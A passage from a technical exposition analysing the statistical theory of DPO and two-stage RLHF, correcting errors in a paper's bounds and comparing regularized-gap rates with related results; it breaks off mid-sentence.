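Theorem 4.2 states that, with the same probability, the DPO policy $\tilde\pi$ satisfies

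$$G(\tilde\pi)-D(\tilde\pi)\asymp\Lambda_P\left(\lambda\beta B^2+\frac{d_P+1}{n\beta}\right),$$

provided that $n$ is at least of order $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P^\dagger)/(\beta B^2)$. The symbol $\asymp$ means that the left side lies between two constant multiples of the right side.

As before, $F$ and $B$ limit the lengths of the reward and policy parameters. The factor $S_R = 1/(2+e^{-2F}+e^{2F})$ is $\gamma$ from the earlier discussion of lopsided comparisons, with $m=2F$. At $F=1$, dividing by $S_R$ multiplies the error by 9.5. The DPO theorem includes the corresponding factor in its constant rather than writing it out.

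The coverage number $\Lambda_R = \|(\Sigma_R+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\|_2$ is the worst-direction factor from earlier, computed from $\Sigma_R$, the matrix of reward-feature differences. $\Lambda_P$ and $\Sigma_P$ are the same quantities for policy features. If the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_R$ is $s$, then $\Lambda_R = 1/\sqrt{s+\lambda}$. In the sample-size condition, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P^\dagger)$ is the sum of $1/s_i$ over the nonzero eigenvalues $s_i$ of $\Sigma_P$, so it grows when some direction is rarely compared, as the coverage numbers do.

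The term $D(\pi)$ equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the earlier example with two responses, it is 0.220 for the reference policy, 0.088 for the policy learned from 100 labels, and $-0.127$ for the policy that always picks the first response. Lemma 4.2 of the paper gives the upper limit

$$D(\pi)\le\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

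where $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ maximizes plain reward. If the reference policy gives the best response a probability of 1 percent, the first term is $\beta\ln 100$, or 0.46 at $\beta=0.1$. Since rewards run only from 0 to 1, this is a large allowance, and more labels don't reduce it.

The coverage numbers affect how the bounds grow with dimension, although Nika and colleagues leave them out of their summary table and discussion, as if they were constants. Features have length at most 1, so feature differences have length at most 2, and the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_R$ add up to at most 4. The smallest of the $d_R$ eigenvalues is therefore at most $4/d_R$. When $\lambda$ is negligible, this gives $\Lambda_R \ge \sqrt{d_R}/2$, and likewise for $\Lambda_P$. With 1,000 features, neither number can be below 15.8 for any choice of comparisons. The two-stage bound $\Lambda_R\sqrt{d_R/n}$ then grows at least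 in proportion to $d_R$ rather than to its square root.

### The proof for the two-stage method

Let $\hat J$ be the KL-penalized objective $J$ with the fitted reward in place of the true one. The proof splits the regularized gap into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle part would be at most zero if the second stage maximized $\hat J$ exactly. It maximizes an average over the prompts in the dataset instead of over all prompts, which adds an error of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ and no dependence on dimension. In the first and last parts the KL penalties cancel, because the penalty depends only on the policy. What remains is

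$$(\omega^*-\hat\omega)^\top v, \qquad v=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\phi(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}\phi(x,y)\big].$$

The reward error therefore matters only along $v$, the difference between the average features of the two policies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product is at most

$$\|v\|_{(\Sigma_R+\lambda I)^{-1}}\cdot\|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|_{\Sigma_R+\lambda I},$$

where $\|u\|_M=\sqrt{u^\top M u}$. Since $v$ has length at most 2, the first factor is at most $2\Lambda_R$. Using this maximum length is simple but wasteful, because $v$ shrinks as $\hat\pi$ approaches $\pi^*$.

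For the second factor, Nika and colleagues use Lemma 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|_{\Sigma_R+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d_R+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda F^2}$$

for a constant $C$, where $\gamma$ plays the role of $S_R$. The reasoning is standard for maximum likelihood. At the true parameter, the gradient of the loss is an average of $n$ independent errors with mean zero, and in the appropriate norm its length is about $\sqrt{d_R/n}$. The loss curves upward at a rate of at least $\gamma$ in the directions that the data cover, so the minimum can't be further away than about $\sqrt{d_R/n}/\gamma$.

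The term $\lambda F^2$ comes from adding $\lambda I$ to the matrix. Zhu and colleagues note that $\lambda$ can be 0 if the matrix is invertible. Otherwise they suggest $\lambda=(d_R+\log(1/\delta))/(F^2\gamma^2n)$, which makes the two terms under the root equal. This choice is nearly optimal, but it can't make up for missing data. If no comparison involves some direction, then $\Lambda_R=1/\sqrt\lambda$, and the whole bound is at least $(1/\sqrt\lambda)\sqrt{\lambda F^2}=F$ for every $n$.

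### The proof for DPO

Let $\tilde\theta$ be DPO's estimate and $\theta^*$ the parameter of the optimal policy. As the closed form showed, the regularized gap equals $\beta$ times the average KL divergence from $\tilde\pi$ to $\pi^*$. For log-linear policies this is

$$\beta\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\tilde\pi}\,\psi(x,y)^\top(\tilde\theta-\theta^*)+A(\theta^*)-A(\tilde\theta)\Big],\qquad A(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\log\sum_y e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,y)}.$$

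The function $A$ is the average logarithm of the policy's normalizer, called the log-partition function. Its gradient at $\tilde\theta$ is the average feature vector under $\tilde\pi$, and its second derivatives form the covariance matrix of the features. Because features are bounded, this covariance is bounded too, so $A$ is smooth: it can't rise above its tangent plane by more than $\|\theta^*-\tilde\theta\|_2^2$ at $\theta^*$. The tangent term cancels the first term in the brackets exactly, which leaves

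$$J(\pi^*)-J(\tilde\pi)\le\beta\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2.$$

The gap is quadratic in the parameter error because small changes to the policy have no first-order effect on $J$ at its optimum, $\pi^*$. This is why the DPO bound contains $1/n$ instead of the $1/\sqrt n$ in the two-stage bound.

The last step is to convert ordinary length into the norm in which maximum likelihood is accurate:

$$\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2\le\big\|(\Sigma_P+\lambda I)^{-1}\big\|_2\;\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2_{\Sigma_P+\lambda I}.$$

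This is where the appendix goes wrong. Nika and colleagues replace the first factor on the right by $\Lambda_P$, but they defined $\Lambda_P$ with the exponent $-1/2$, so the factor is $\Lambda_P^2$. Their argument therefore proves an upper bound of order

$$\frac{\Lambda_P^2\,(d_P+1)}{\beta n}+\beta\lambda\Lambda_P^2B^2.$$

A tighter proof can't restore the first power of $\Lambda_P$. Suppose one prompt has three responses with the same true reward and a single policy feature equal to 0, $s$ and 1. The reference policy is uniform, and annotators compare only the first two responses. Then $\Lambda_P=1/s$ without regularization. The estimated implicit-reward difference between the first two responses has variance of about $4/n$, so $\tilde\theta$ has variance of about $4/(\beta^2s^2n)$. For large $n$, the expected regularized gap is about $0.44\,\Lambda_P^2/(\beta n)$ when $s$ is small. At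 $s=0.01$ this is $4{,}400/(\beta n)$, about 22 times the $200/(\beta n)$ given by the printed expression. At $s=0.001$ the gap is about 220 times the printed expression, so no constant factor can correct Theorem 4.2 as printed.

The appendix also has the wrong power of $\beta$ in the lemma behind Theorem 4.2, although the theorem itself is right in this respect. The appendix cites a theorem of Shah and colleagues as giving a squared estimation error $\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2_{\Sigma_P}$ of order $d_P/(\beta n)$. Multiplying this by the $\beta$ in front would give $d_P/n$, which does not depend on temperature. But the model of Shah and colleagues divides score differences by a noise level $\sigma$ and has squared error of order $\sigma^2d/n$. DPO multiplies $\theta$ by $\beta$, so $\sigma=1/\beta$ and the squared error is of order $d_P/(\beta^2n)$. Multiplying this by $\beta$ gives $d_P/(\beta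 n)$, as Theorem 4.2 states.

The same substitution gives a minimum sample of order $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P^\dagger)/(\beta^2B^2)$, but Theorem 4.2 has $\beta$ in place of $\beta^2$. Shah and colleagues need this minimum only for their lower bound, because with fewer comparisons the limit on the parameters' size rules out errors as large as that bound would require. Their upper bound for maximum likelihood holds at any sample size.

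### Where the lower bounds come from

The symbol $\asymp$ means that some problem in the class is as hard as the upper bound allows. For the two-stage method, Nika and colleagues take this claim from Theorem 3.10 of Zhu and colleagues. That theorem shows that if $d>6$, the coverage factor $\Lambda$ is at least 2, and the number of samples $n$ is at least of order $d\Lambda^2$, then for any learner there is a problem where the unregularized gap is at least of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$.

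This result doesn't transfer as directly as they suggest. The factor $\Lambda$ of Zhu and colleagues measures how well the data cover the best policy alone, and it can be 2 in any dimension. The factor $\Lambda_R$ measures how well the data cover the worst direction, and it is at least about $\sqrt{d_R}/2$. A hard problem from the first class therefore doesn't necessarily belong to the second. The theorem also applies to every learner, including DPO, so it can't show that the two-stage method is worse.

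For this construction, Nika and colleagues also assume that the reference policy is optimal. Zhu and colleagues' learner has no such reference policy. If it did, it could ignore the comparisons, return the reference policy and have no error. When $\beta$ is large, the two-stage method returns a policy close to the reference policy. The proof therefore leaves open whether the two-stage method's regularized gap can be as large as $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ at a fixed temperature.

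The lower bound for DPO uses features for which $A$ is strongly convex, meaning that it rises above its tangent plane by at least $\frac{\kappa}{2}\|\theta^*-\tilde\theta\|_2^2$ for some $\kappa>0$. The regularized gap is then at least $\frac{\beta\kappa}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|_2^2$, and the lower bound of Shah and colleagues limits how small the parameter error can be. The result would be of order $d_P/(\beta n)$ if $\kappa$ were constant, but $\kappa$ must shrink as the dimension grows. The eigenvalues of the feature covariance add up to at most 1, so the smallest, and hence $\kappa$, is at most $1/d_P$. This cancels the factor $d_P$, so the argument as written proves only a bound of order $1/(\beta n)$.

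The proof bounds the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_P$ by 1, but when the comparisons are spread evenly over the directions, this eigenvalue is of order $1/d_P$. Using that value restores the missing dimension factor in the lower bound, so the rate $d_P/(\beta n)$ is right for well-spread data. The lower bound still contains no coverage number, so it doesn't match the upper bound when some directions are poorly covered.

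### How Nika and colleagues read the bounds

Nika and colleagues set $D$ aside when comparing the two methods. They expect the two-stage method to do better when $d_R=d_P$ and the sample is small, because its bound grows with $\sqrt{d_R}$ while the DPO bound grows with $d_P$. They expect its advantage to be larger when $d_R$ is much smaller than $d_P$. When $n$ is much larger than the dimension, they expect DPO to do better because its bound falls faster as $n$ grows.

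For example, if $d_R=d_P=1{,}000$, $\beta=0.1$, and all constants and both coverage numbers are 1, the bounds are $\sqrt{1{,}000/n}$ and $10{,}000/n$.

| Comparisons $n$ | Two-stage bound | DPO bound |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.41 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.010 |

The two bounds cross where $\sqrt{d/n}=d/(\beta n)$, at $n=d/\beta^2=100{,}000$. This crossing point is very sensitive to temperature, and would be 4,000 comparisons at $\beta=0.5$ and 10 million at $\beta=0.01$.

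It is also sensitive to coverage. With the corrected factor $\Lambda_P^2$ and equal coverage numbers $\Lambda$, the bounds cross at $n=\Lambda^2d/\beta^2$. Since $\Lambda$ is at least 15.8 here, they cross at no fewer than 25 million comparisons, instead of at 100,000. At 100,000 comparisons, the two-stage bound is then at least 1.58, which exceeds the largest possible gap in reward. The table is useful for seeing how the formulas behave, but not for deciding which method suits a dataset of a given size.

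As for temperature, the two-stage bound depends on $\beta$ only through $D$, and Nika and colleagues point out that one can effectively set $\beta=0$ to remove that term. DPO can't do this, because $\beta$ is in the denominator of its bound. Write $K$ for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A small $\beta$ reduces the penalty term $\beta K$ and increases the estimation term $d_P/(\beta n)$. Their sum is lowest at

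$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{d_P}{nK}},\qquad\text{where it equals}\quad 2\sqrt{\frac{d_PK}{n}}.$$

Treating $K$ as a constant, they recommend a $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives an error of the same order. DPO's advantage in $n$ then disappears, and they conclude that the main remaining difference is between $d_R$ and $d_P$. But $K$ may be large. With 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 comparisons, the sum is 0.2 if $K=1$, but if $K=25$ it is 1.0, which again guarantees nothing.

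Correcting $\Lambda_P$ to $\Lambda_P^2$ in the estimation term makes the tuned bounds more alike. The minimum of the sum becomes $2\Lambda_P\sqrt{d_PK/n}$, which is linear in the coverage number, as is the two-stage bound $\Lambda_R\sqrt{d_R/n}$. The printed first power would give $2\sqrt{\Lambda_Pd_PK/n}$ and wrongly make DPO seem less sensitive to poor coverage.

### Fewer comparisons than parameters

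The bounds don't support Nika and colleagues' further conclusion that the two-stage method has the smaller gap whenever $n<d$, which they say is "usually the case for large language models". Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1. In the table, the two-stage bound is above 1 for every $n$ below 1,000, and the DPO bound is above 10 in the same range. Even the worst possible policy satisfies both bounds, so they don't show which method has the smaller gap.

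When there are fewer comparisons than parameters ($n<d$), the full formulas in both theorems also give no better limits than the model's definition does, for any choice of $\lambda$. A matrix built from $n$ comparisons has rank at most $n$, so some direction has no data and the two-stage bound is at least $F$. Rewards in this model lie between 0 and $F$, so no gap in reward can exceed $F$ anyway. For DPO, the $\lambda$ term in the corrected bound is $4\beta B^2$ with the constant from the proof. The same value follows without any data, because two parameter vectors of length at most $B$ differ by at most $2B$.

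The lower bounds don't help either, because both hold only above a minimum sample size. The condition of Zhu and colleagues, with its constant set to 1, requires at least $4d$ comparisons. For DPO, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P^\dagger)$ is at least $d_P^2/4$ when $\Sigma_P$ is invertible, which is 250,000 in the running example. If $B=10$, as the policy class may require at $\beta=0.1$, the corrected condition requires at least 250,000 comparisons.

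Whether language models are in this regime depends on what $d$ counts. If only the scoring layer of a reward model is trainable, $d$ is 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, and a dataset of 50,000 comparisons is much larger. If $d$ counts all of the network's parameters, $n$ is far smaller than $d$, but then the features change during training, so neither theorem applies. The two-stage method may still do better with little data, especially if the reward is simpler than the policy, but showing this requires a different argument (see the section on unequal dimensions).

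### Stopping after a finite number of steps

Both theorems assume exact optimization. Nika and colleagues then drop this assumption and bound how far the algorithms are from the exact solution after $t$ steps. The symbols $\hat\omega$ and $\tilde\theta$ now denote the exact minimizers of the two losses on the dataset.

| Theorem | What the algorithm trains | Bound after $t$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | Reward model, by gradient descent | $\lVert\omega_t-\hat\omega\rVert^2_{\Sigma_R}\le O\big((1-\frac1n)^t\big)$ |
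| 5.2 | Two-stage policy, by a form of natural policy gradient | Shortfall in penalized fitted reward $\le O\big(\frac1\beta e^{-(t-1)}\big)$ |
| 5.3 | DPO policy, by gradient descent | $\lVert\theta_t-\tilde\theta\rVert^2_{\Sigma_P}\le O\big(\frac1\beta(1-\frac\beta n)^t\big)$ |

Natural policy gradient is a reinforcement learning method that rescales each step according to the policy's features. In all three results the error shrinks exponentially in $t$, though the details are unreliable. The proof of Theorem 5.1 bounds the length of the gradient below by a positive number at every parameter, which would mean the loss has no minimum inside the allowed region. But in the earlier example, where 70 of 100 annotators preferred the first response, the gradient is zero at a reward difference of 0.847. Gradient descent on this loss still converges exponentially because, within a bounded region,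 logistic loss is strongly convex along the directions that the data cover. The speed depends on how evenly the data cover those directions and need not slow down as $n$ grows.

The proof for DPO repeats this argument and also drops a factor of $\beta$. Restoring it changes the rate from $1-\beta/n$ to $1-c/n$, for some $c$ that doesn't vanish as $\beta$ becomes small. This agrees with the earlier observation that, with shared features, DPO follows the same path as the reward model if its learning rate is $1/\beta^2$ times as large.

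Theorem 5.2 requires the feature vectors of all responses to all prompts in the dataset to be linearly independent. With $Y$ possible responses per prompt, this requires $d_P\ge nY$, so $n$ can be at most half of $d_P$ even with only two responses. The theorem therefore applies only where the statistical bounds are trivial. Nika and colleagues consider the assumption harmless because one can always construct richer features, but doing so raises $d_P$, on which their DPO bound depends.

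The rate $e^{-(t-1)}$ also leaves out a constant. The appendix has $e^{-C(t-1)}$, with

$$C=\frac1Y\exp\Big(-\frac1\beta-4\Big(B+\frac1\beta\Big)\sqrt Y\Big).$$

For two responses with $\beta=0.1$ and $B=10$, $C$ is about $10^{-54}$, so the bound doesn't guarantee noticeable progress in any feasible number of steps. Actual training may be much faster. With shared features, the second stage has a closed-form solution and needs no iteration.

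Nika and colleagues add the optimization errors to the statistical ones, so after $t$ steps the regularized gap is at most of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}+(1-1/n)^t+e^{-t}/\beta$ for the two-stage method and $d_P/(\beta n)+\frac1\beta(1-\beta/n)^t$ for DPO. As $t$ grows, the terms containing it vanish and the original bounds remain, so the comparison of how the two methods use data doesn't change. At $n=100{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$, taking the printed rates at face value with constants of 1, the two-stage method needs about 230,000 steps to bring its optimization error down to 0.1, and DPO needs about 4.6 million. The extra steps take more computing time but require no further labels.

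## Is the difference in rates a difference between the methods?

The difference in rates comes from a loose step in the proof for the two-stage method, not from the methods themselves. When the reward and the policy share features, the two-stage method and DPO return the same policy, so $\sqrt{d/n}$ and $d/(\beta n)$ are two upper bounds on the same error. If we ignore coverage, the smaller bound applies to both methods. At a fixed temperature $\beta$, the regularized gap of either method shrinks like $d/(\beta n)$ once there are enough labels. The slower rate, $\sqrt{d/n}$, is the right one for the unregularized gap with $\beta$ close to zero.

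### The regularized gap is a KL divergence

As the closed form showed, the regularized gap of any policy $\pi$ is $\beta$ times its average KL divergence from the optimal policy:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The identity is exact and does not require linearity. It requires only that $\pi^*$ is the best of all policies, not just the best in a restricted class.

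Now let the policy be log-linear with parameter $\theta=\theta^*+\Delta$. The divergence is zero at $\Delta=0$ and never negative, so its expansion has no linear term. To second order,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_\theta)\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta^\top I\,\Delta,\qquad I=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\phi(x,y)\big].$$

The matrix $I$ is the policy's Fisher information. It is large in the directions where a small change of parameters changes the policy a lot. With shared features, a policy error of $\Delta$ corresponds to a reward error of $\hat\omega-\omega^*=\beta\Delta$, so the same gap in terms of the fitted reward is

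$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,(\hat\omega-\omega^*)^\top I\,(\hat\omega-\omega^*)=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big].$$

Only the variance of the reward error matters, because an error that is equal for all responses to a prompt doesn't change the policy. The factor $1/\beta$ comes from dividing the reward error by $\beta$, squaring the result, and multiplying by the $\beta$ in front of the divergence.

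The rest is standard theory of maximum likelihood. Let $\delta$ be the feature difference of a compared pair and $u$ its true reward difference. For large $n$, the covariance matrix of $\hat\omega$ is about $F^{-1}/n$, where $F=\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)\,\delta\delta^\top]$ and $\sigma'(u)=\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$. The expected regularized gap is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{2\beta n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I F^{-1}\big).$$

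Suppose annotators compare pairs drawn independently from $\pi^*$, and the rewards are nearly equal. Then $\sigma'(u)\approx 1/4$, the average of $\delta\delta^\top$ is $2I$, and $F\approx I/2$. The trace is $2d$, and the expected gap is $d/(\beta n)$. Worse coverage makes the trace larger but doesn't change the dependence on $n$. The calculation is the same whether $\hat\omega$ came from a reward model or from DPO's implicit reward.

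### The two-response example with more labels

Return to the prompt with two responses, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.5$, and suppose that the true preference for the first response is exactly 70 percent. The optimal policy picks that response with probability 0.845, so the variance of its choice is $0.845\times0.155=0.131$. The estimated reward difference has variance $1/(0.21\,n)=4.76/n$. The expected regularized gap is then

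$$\frac{1}{2\times0.5}\times0.131\times\frac{4.76}{n}\approx\frac{0.62}{n}.$$

The unregularized gap instead tends to 0.131 as the number of labels grows, because the optimal policy still picks the worse response 15.5 percent of the time and loses 0.847 in reward each time.

| Comparisons $n$ | Average regularized gap | Typical deviation of the unregularized gap from 0.131 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0062 | 0.048 |
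| 1,000 | 0.00062 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.000062 | 0.005 |

The last column shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Because $\pi^*$ doesn't maximize plain reward, small changes to it have a first-order effect on the unregularized gap. Overestimating the reward difference lowers the gap and underestimating it raises the gap, in proportion to the error. So both rates appear in this example, for the same policy, which either method would return.

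### Where the two-stage proof loses a factor

Nika and colleagues bound the two-stage gap by $(\omega^*-\hat\omega)^\top v$, where $v$ is the difference in average features between $\pi^*$ and the learned policy. They then use only the maximum length of $v$, so the resulting bound is linear in the reward error, which is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

But $v$ is itself small when the reward error is small. To first order, $v\approx-I(\hat\omega-\omega^*)/\beta$. Substituting this gives

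$$(\omega^*-\hat\omega)^\top v\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\,(\hat\omega-\omega^*)^\top I\,(\hat\omega-\omega^*),$$

which is quadratic in the error and hence of order $d/(\beta n)$. It is twice the true gap. The other half went missing when they replaced the middle part of their decomposition by its upper limit of zero, although it equals $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)$. Their extra term of order $1/\sqrt n$, for optimizing over the prompts in the dataset instead of all prompts, also disappears here, since the closed form is optimal for each prompt separately.

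The DPO proof kept the quadratic form from the start. The two theorems therefore differ in how carefully they treat the same estimator.

The linear bound is not always wasteful. If $\beta$ is much smaller than the reward error, a small mistake in the reward can move the policy from one response to another, and $v$ is then no longer small. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, has a neat way to see both cases at once. Suppose one of two responses is better by $g$, the learner can't tell which, and the reference policy is uniform. Whatever probability the learner chooses, its regularized gaps in the two possible cases add up to at least

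$$2\beta\log\cosh\Big(\frac{g}{2\beta}\Big).$$

This error is about $g^2/(4\beta)$ when $g$ is much smaller than $\beta$, and about $g$ when it is much larger. With $n$ comparisons, nobody can reliably detect a difference of order $1/\sqrt n$. Setting $g=1/\sqrt n$ therefore gives an unavoidable error of order $1/\sqrt n$ when $n$ is below about $1/\beta^2$, and of order $1/(\beta n)$ when $n$ is above it.

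With $d$ parameters, the switch from the slow rate to the fast one comes at about $n=d/\beta^2$, which is 100,000 comparisons for $d=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$. The two printed bounds also crossed at this point. With shared features, the worst-case error of both methods switches rates there, and neither method overtakes the other.

Liu's own theorems concern a different problem, in which the learner knows the rewards but must estimate how its actions change the state, but the pattern is the same. In simulations with $N$ samples per action in each state, for $N$ from a hundred to 30 million, the worst-case error fell first like $1/\sqrt N$ and then like $1/N$, and stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted formula. The exact large-sample constant also has the form derived above, a Fisher-weighted variance divided by $2\beta$, and it agreed with the measured error to within 2.1 percent on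 seven test problems.

### Fast rates for learning through a reward model

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) were the first to prove the fast rate for reward-based learning from preferences, in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. They find the same looseness in earlier analyses of KL-regularized RLHF, which used techniques from problems with no penalty and so obtained the rate for those problems.

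They count the comparisons needed to bring the regularized gap down to $\varepsilon$. A rate of $1/\sqrt n$ means that this number grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, and a rate of $1/n$ means that it grows like $1/\varepsilon$. Let $N$ now be the covering number of the reward class, the number of functions needed to approximate every reward in it to accuracy $\varepsilon$. For linear rewards, $\log N$ is about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Their lower bound covers every $\beta$ below 1/4 and every $\varepsilon$ below 1/256. For any algorithm, some problem requires a number of comparisons of order at least

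$$\min\Big(\frac{\log N}{\beta\varepsilon},\;\frac{\log N}{\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

At $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the first expression is a hundred times smaller than the second.

The matching upper bound requires collecting data in two rounds:

1. Annotators compare responses from the reference policy, and the learner fits a reward. This takes a number of comparisons of order $D^2e^B\log N/\beta^2$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward and $D^2$ is a coverage coefficient. At the end of the round, the reward error is below $\beta$ for every response, up to a shift for each prompt.
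2. The learner computes the optimal policy for that reward, and annotators compare responses from this intermediate policy. This takes a number of order $e^B\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$. The learner then refits the reward on all the data and computes the final policy.

The second round works because the gap depends on the reward error under policies close to $\pi^*$, as the variance formula shows. Once the reward error is below $\beta$, the log-probabilities of the intermediate policy are within a constant of those of the relevant policies, so its responses supply the right data. (The lemma behind this step is the variance formula with coefficient $1/\beta$ instead of $1/(2\beta)$. As printed it is an equality, which can't be right for small errors, but the proof needs only the upper bound.)

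The coefficient $D^2$ compares the largest squared reward error at any response with the average variance of the error under the reference policy. For linear rewards it can be of order $d$ if the reference policy spreads its responses well, but can be much larger otherwise. Since $D^2$ appears only in the first round, it adds a separate term to the bound and doesn't multiply the term in $1/\varepsilon$. For very small $\varepsilon$, the second round dominates and $D^2$ has little effect.

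Zhao and colleagues also give a version with a different notion of coverage, which neither implies the first nor follows from it. Here $C$ is the largest factor by which the probability of any response can rise under a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $2B/\beta$. The number of samples needed is then of order $C e^B\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$, so coverage multiplies the whole bound. At $B=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the permitted divergence is 20, which allows a policy that always gives a response with reference probability $e^{-20}$, so $C$ can be as large as about 500 million.

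Although the method fits a reward, DPO with a matching policy class would return the same policy if trained on the same two rounds of data. Zhao and colleagues caution that the guarantee carries over to DPO only if its implicit reward has an equivalent cap. One can clip a reward model's scores to keep them below $B$, but DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit.

### Matching bounds for DPO, and what they imply for RLHF

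The two-round scheme doesn't say what happens with one fixed dataset, which is the usual situation for DPO. Han and colleagues fill this gap. Their practical question is which pairs of responses to send to annotators, and to answer it they bound the regularized gap of DPO from above and below by the same expression. If annotators label $n$ pairs drawn from a distribution $D$, the upper bound is

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi_n)\le\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^\dagger\big),\qquad \Sigma_D=\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big],$$

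where $\Sigma_D^\dagger$ is the inverse of $\Sigma_D$ on the directions that comparisons can identify.

For well-spread data, the bound depends on the temperature $\beta$ as $d/(\beta n)$, because the inverse of $\Sigma_D$ contributes $1/\beta^2$ and $C$ contains a factor $\beta$. In the two-response example, $I=0.131$ and $\Sigma_D=0.25$, so the trace is 0.52. Multiplying the trace by the exact constant for this example, 1.19, and dividing by $n$ again gives $0.62/n$.

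The trace is more informative than a worst-direction coverage number. A poorly covered direction does little harm if the optimal policy hardly changes along it, because $I$ is then small in that direction too.

For log-linear policies, the upper bound requires the optimal policy to be in the class, features and parameters to be bounded, and $D$ to give some weight to every identifiable direction. Each prompt must also have responses that differ in each of these directions. The lower bound treats the true parameter as random, with a smooth prior density that falls to zero at the edge of the parameter set. For large enough $n$, any estimator that returns a policy in the class has a regularized gap, averaged over the prior and the data, of at least a constant times the average trace divided by $n$. The proof uses the Van Trees inequality, a Bayesian version of the rule that no estimator's variance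 can fall below the inverse of the information in the data.

The lower bound applies to two-stage RLHF with shared features because the method returns a policy in this class, and the upper bound applies because that policy is the same as DPO's. Under these assumptions, both methods have a regularized gap of order $1/n$ at a fixed temperature, and no method can improve on that rate using the same comparisons. However, the prior spreads over all directions of the policy's parameter space, so if the true reward is known to lie in a smaller family, a method that uses this knowledge can do better than the lower bound suggests. The next section covers this case.

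The proof has two weak points. One is that Han and colleagues state that the second derivative of the gap equals $\beta I(\theta)$ at every $\theta$, where $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information of the policy $\pi_\theta$. This is true only at $\theta^*$. For log-linear policies the error is harmless, because the correct integral formula leads to the same inequality.

The constants are a bigger concern because they include the ratio of the largest possible eigenvalue to the smallest, which is used to compare $I(\theta)$ with $I(\theta^*)$ across the whole parameter set. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix of bounded features have a bounded sum, so the smallest must shrink as the dimension grows, and the ratio is at least $4d$. The stated bounds therefore depend on $n$ in the same way but can differ by a factor of order $d^2$. The second-order expansion removes this problem for large $n$,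 because the estimate is then so close to $\theta^*$ that the two matrices are nearly equal.

### Is it fair to compare at one temperature?

The regularized gap is only meaningful at a stated $\beta$, because raising $\beta$ shrinks the gap but also changes the goal. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that a strong enough penalty makes the learning problem trivial, since the reference policy may already be accurate enough without any data. For a single choice with rewards between 0 and 1, a result in Liu bounds the reference policy's regularized gap by $1/(8\beta)$. At $\beta=10$, the gap is therefore at most 0.0125 without any labels.

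Lowering $\beta$ is the more useful direction. Nika and colleagues see an asymmetry here because only the two-stage bound allows $\beta=0$. With shared features, however, the two methods coincide at every positive $\beta$, so lowering it affects both in the same way. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the bound $d/(\beta n)$ goes to infinity, but the error stays finite because the linear bound still applies.

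The error can even fall. The next table uses the two-response example, with a true preference of 70 percent and 10,000 labels.

| $\beta$ | Optimal probability of the first response | Regularized gap | Unregularized gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.00005 | 0.254 |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.00006 | 0.131 |
| 0.25 | 0.967 | 0.00003 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.0000005 | 0.0002 |

At $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy almost always picks the first response, and moderate errors in the reward don't change that. If the two responses were nearly tied, the regularized gap at this temperature would be about $1/(2\beta n)=0.0005$, a thousand times larger. The rate $d/(\beta n)$ is a worst case that describes near-ties, and it can greatly overstate the gap for a prompt with a clear winner.

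There is a real asymmetry in the work needed to change $\beta$. The reward-model loss doesn't contain $\beta$, so engineers can fit the reward once and then try several temperatures in the second stage. The DPO loss does contain it, so they would normally train DPO again for each value. In the log-linear case with shared features even this is unnecessary. If DPO at temperature $\beta$ returned $\tilde\theta$, the solution at temperature $\beta'$ is

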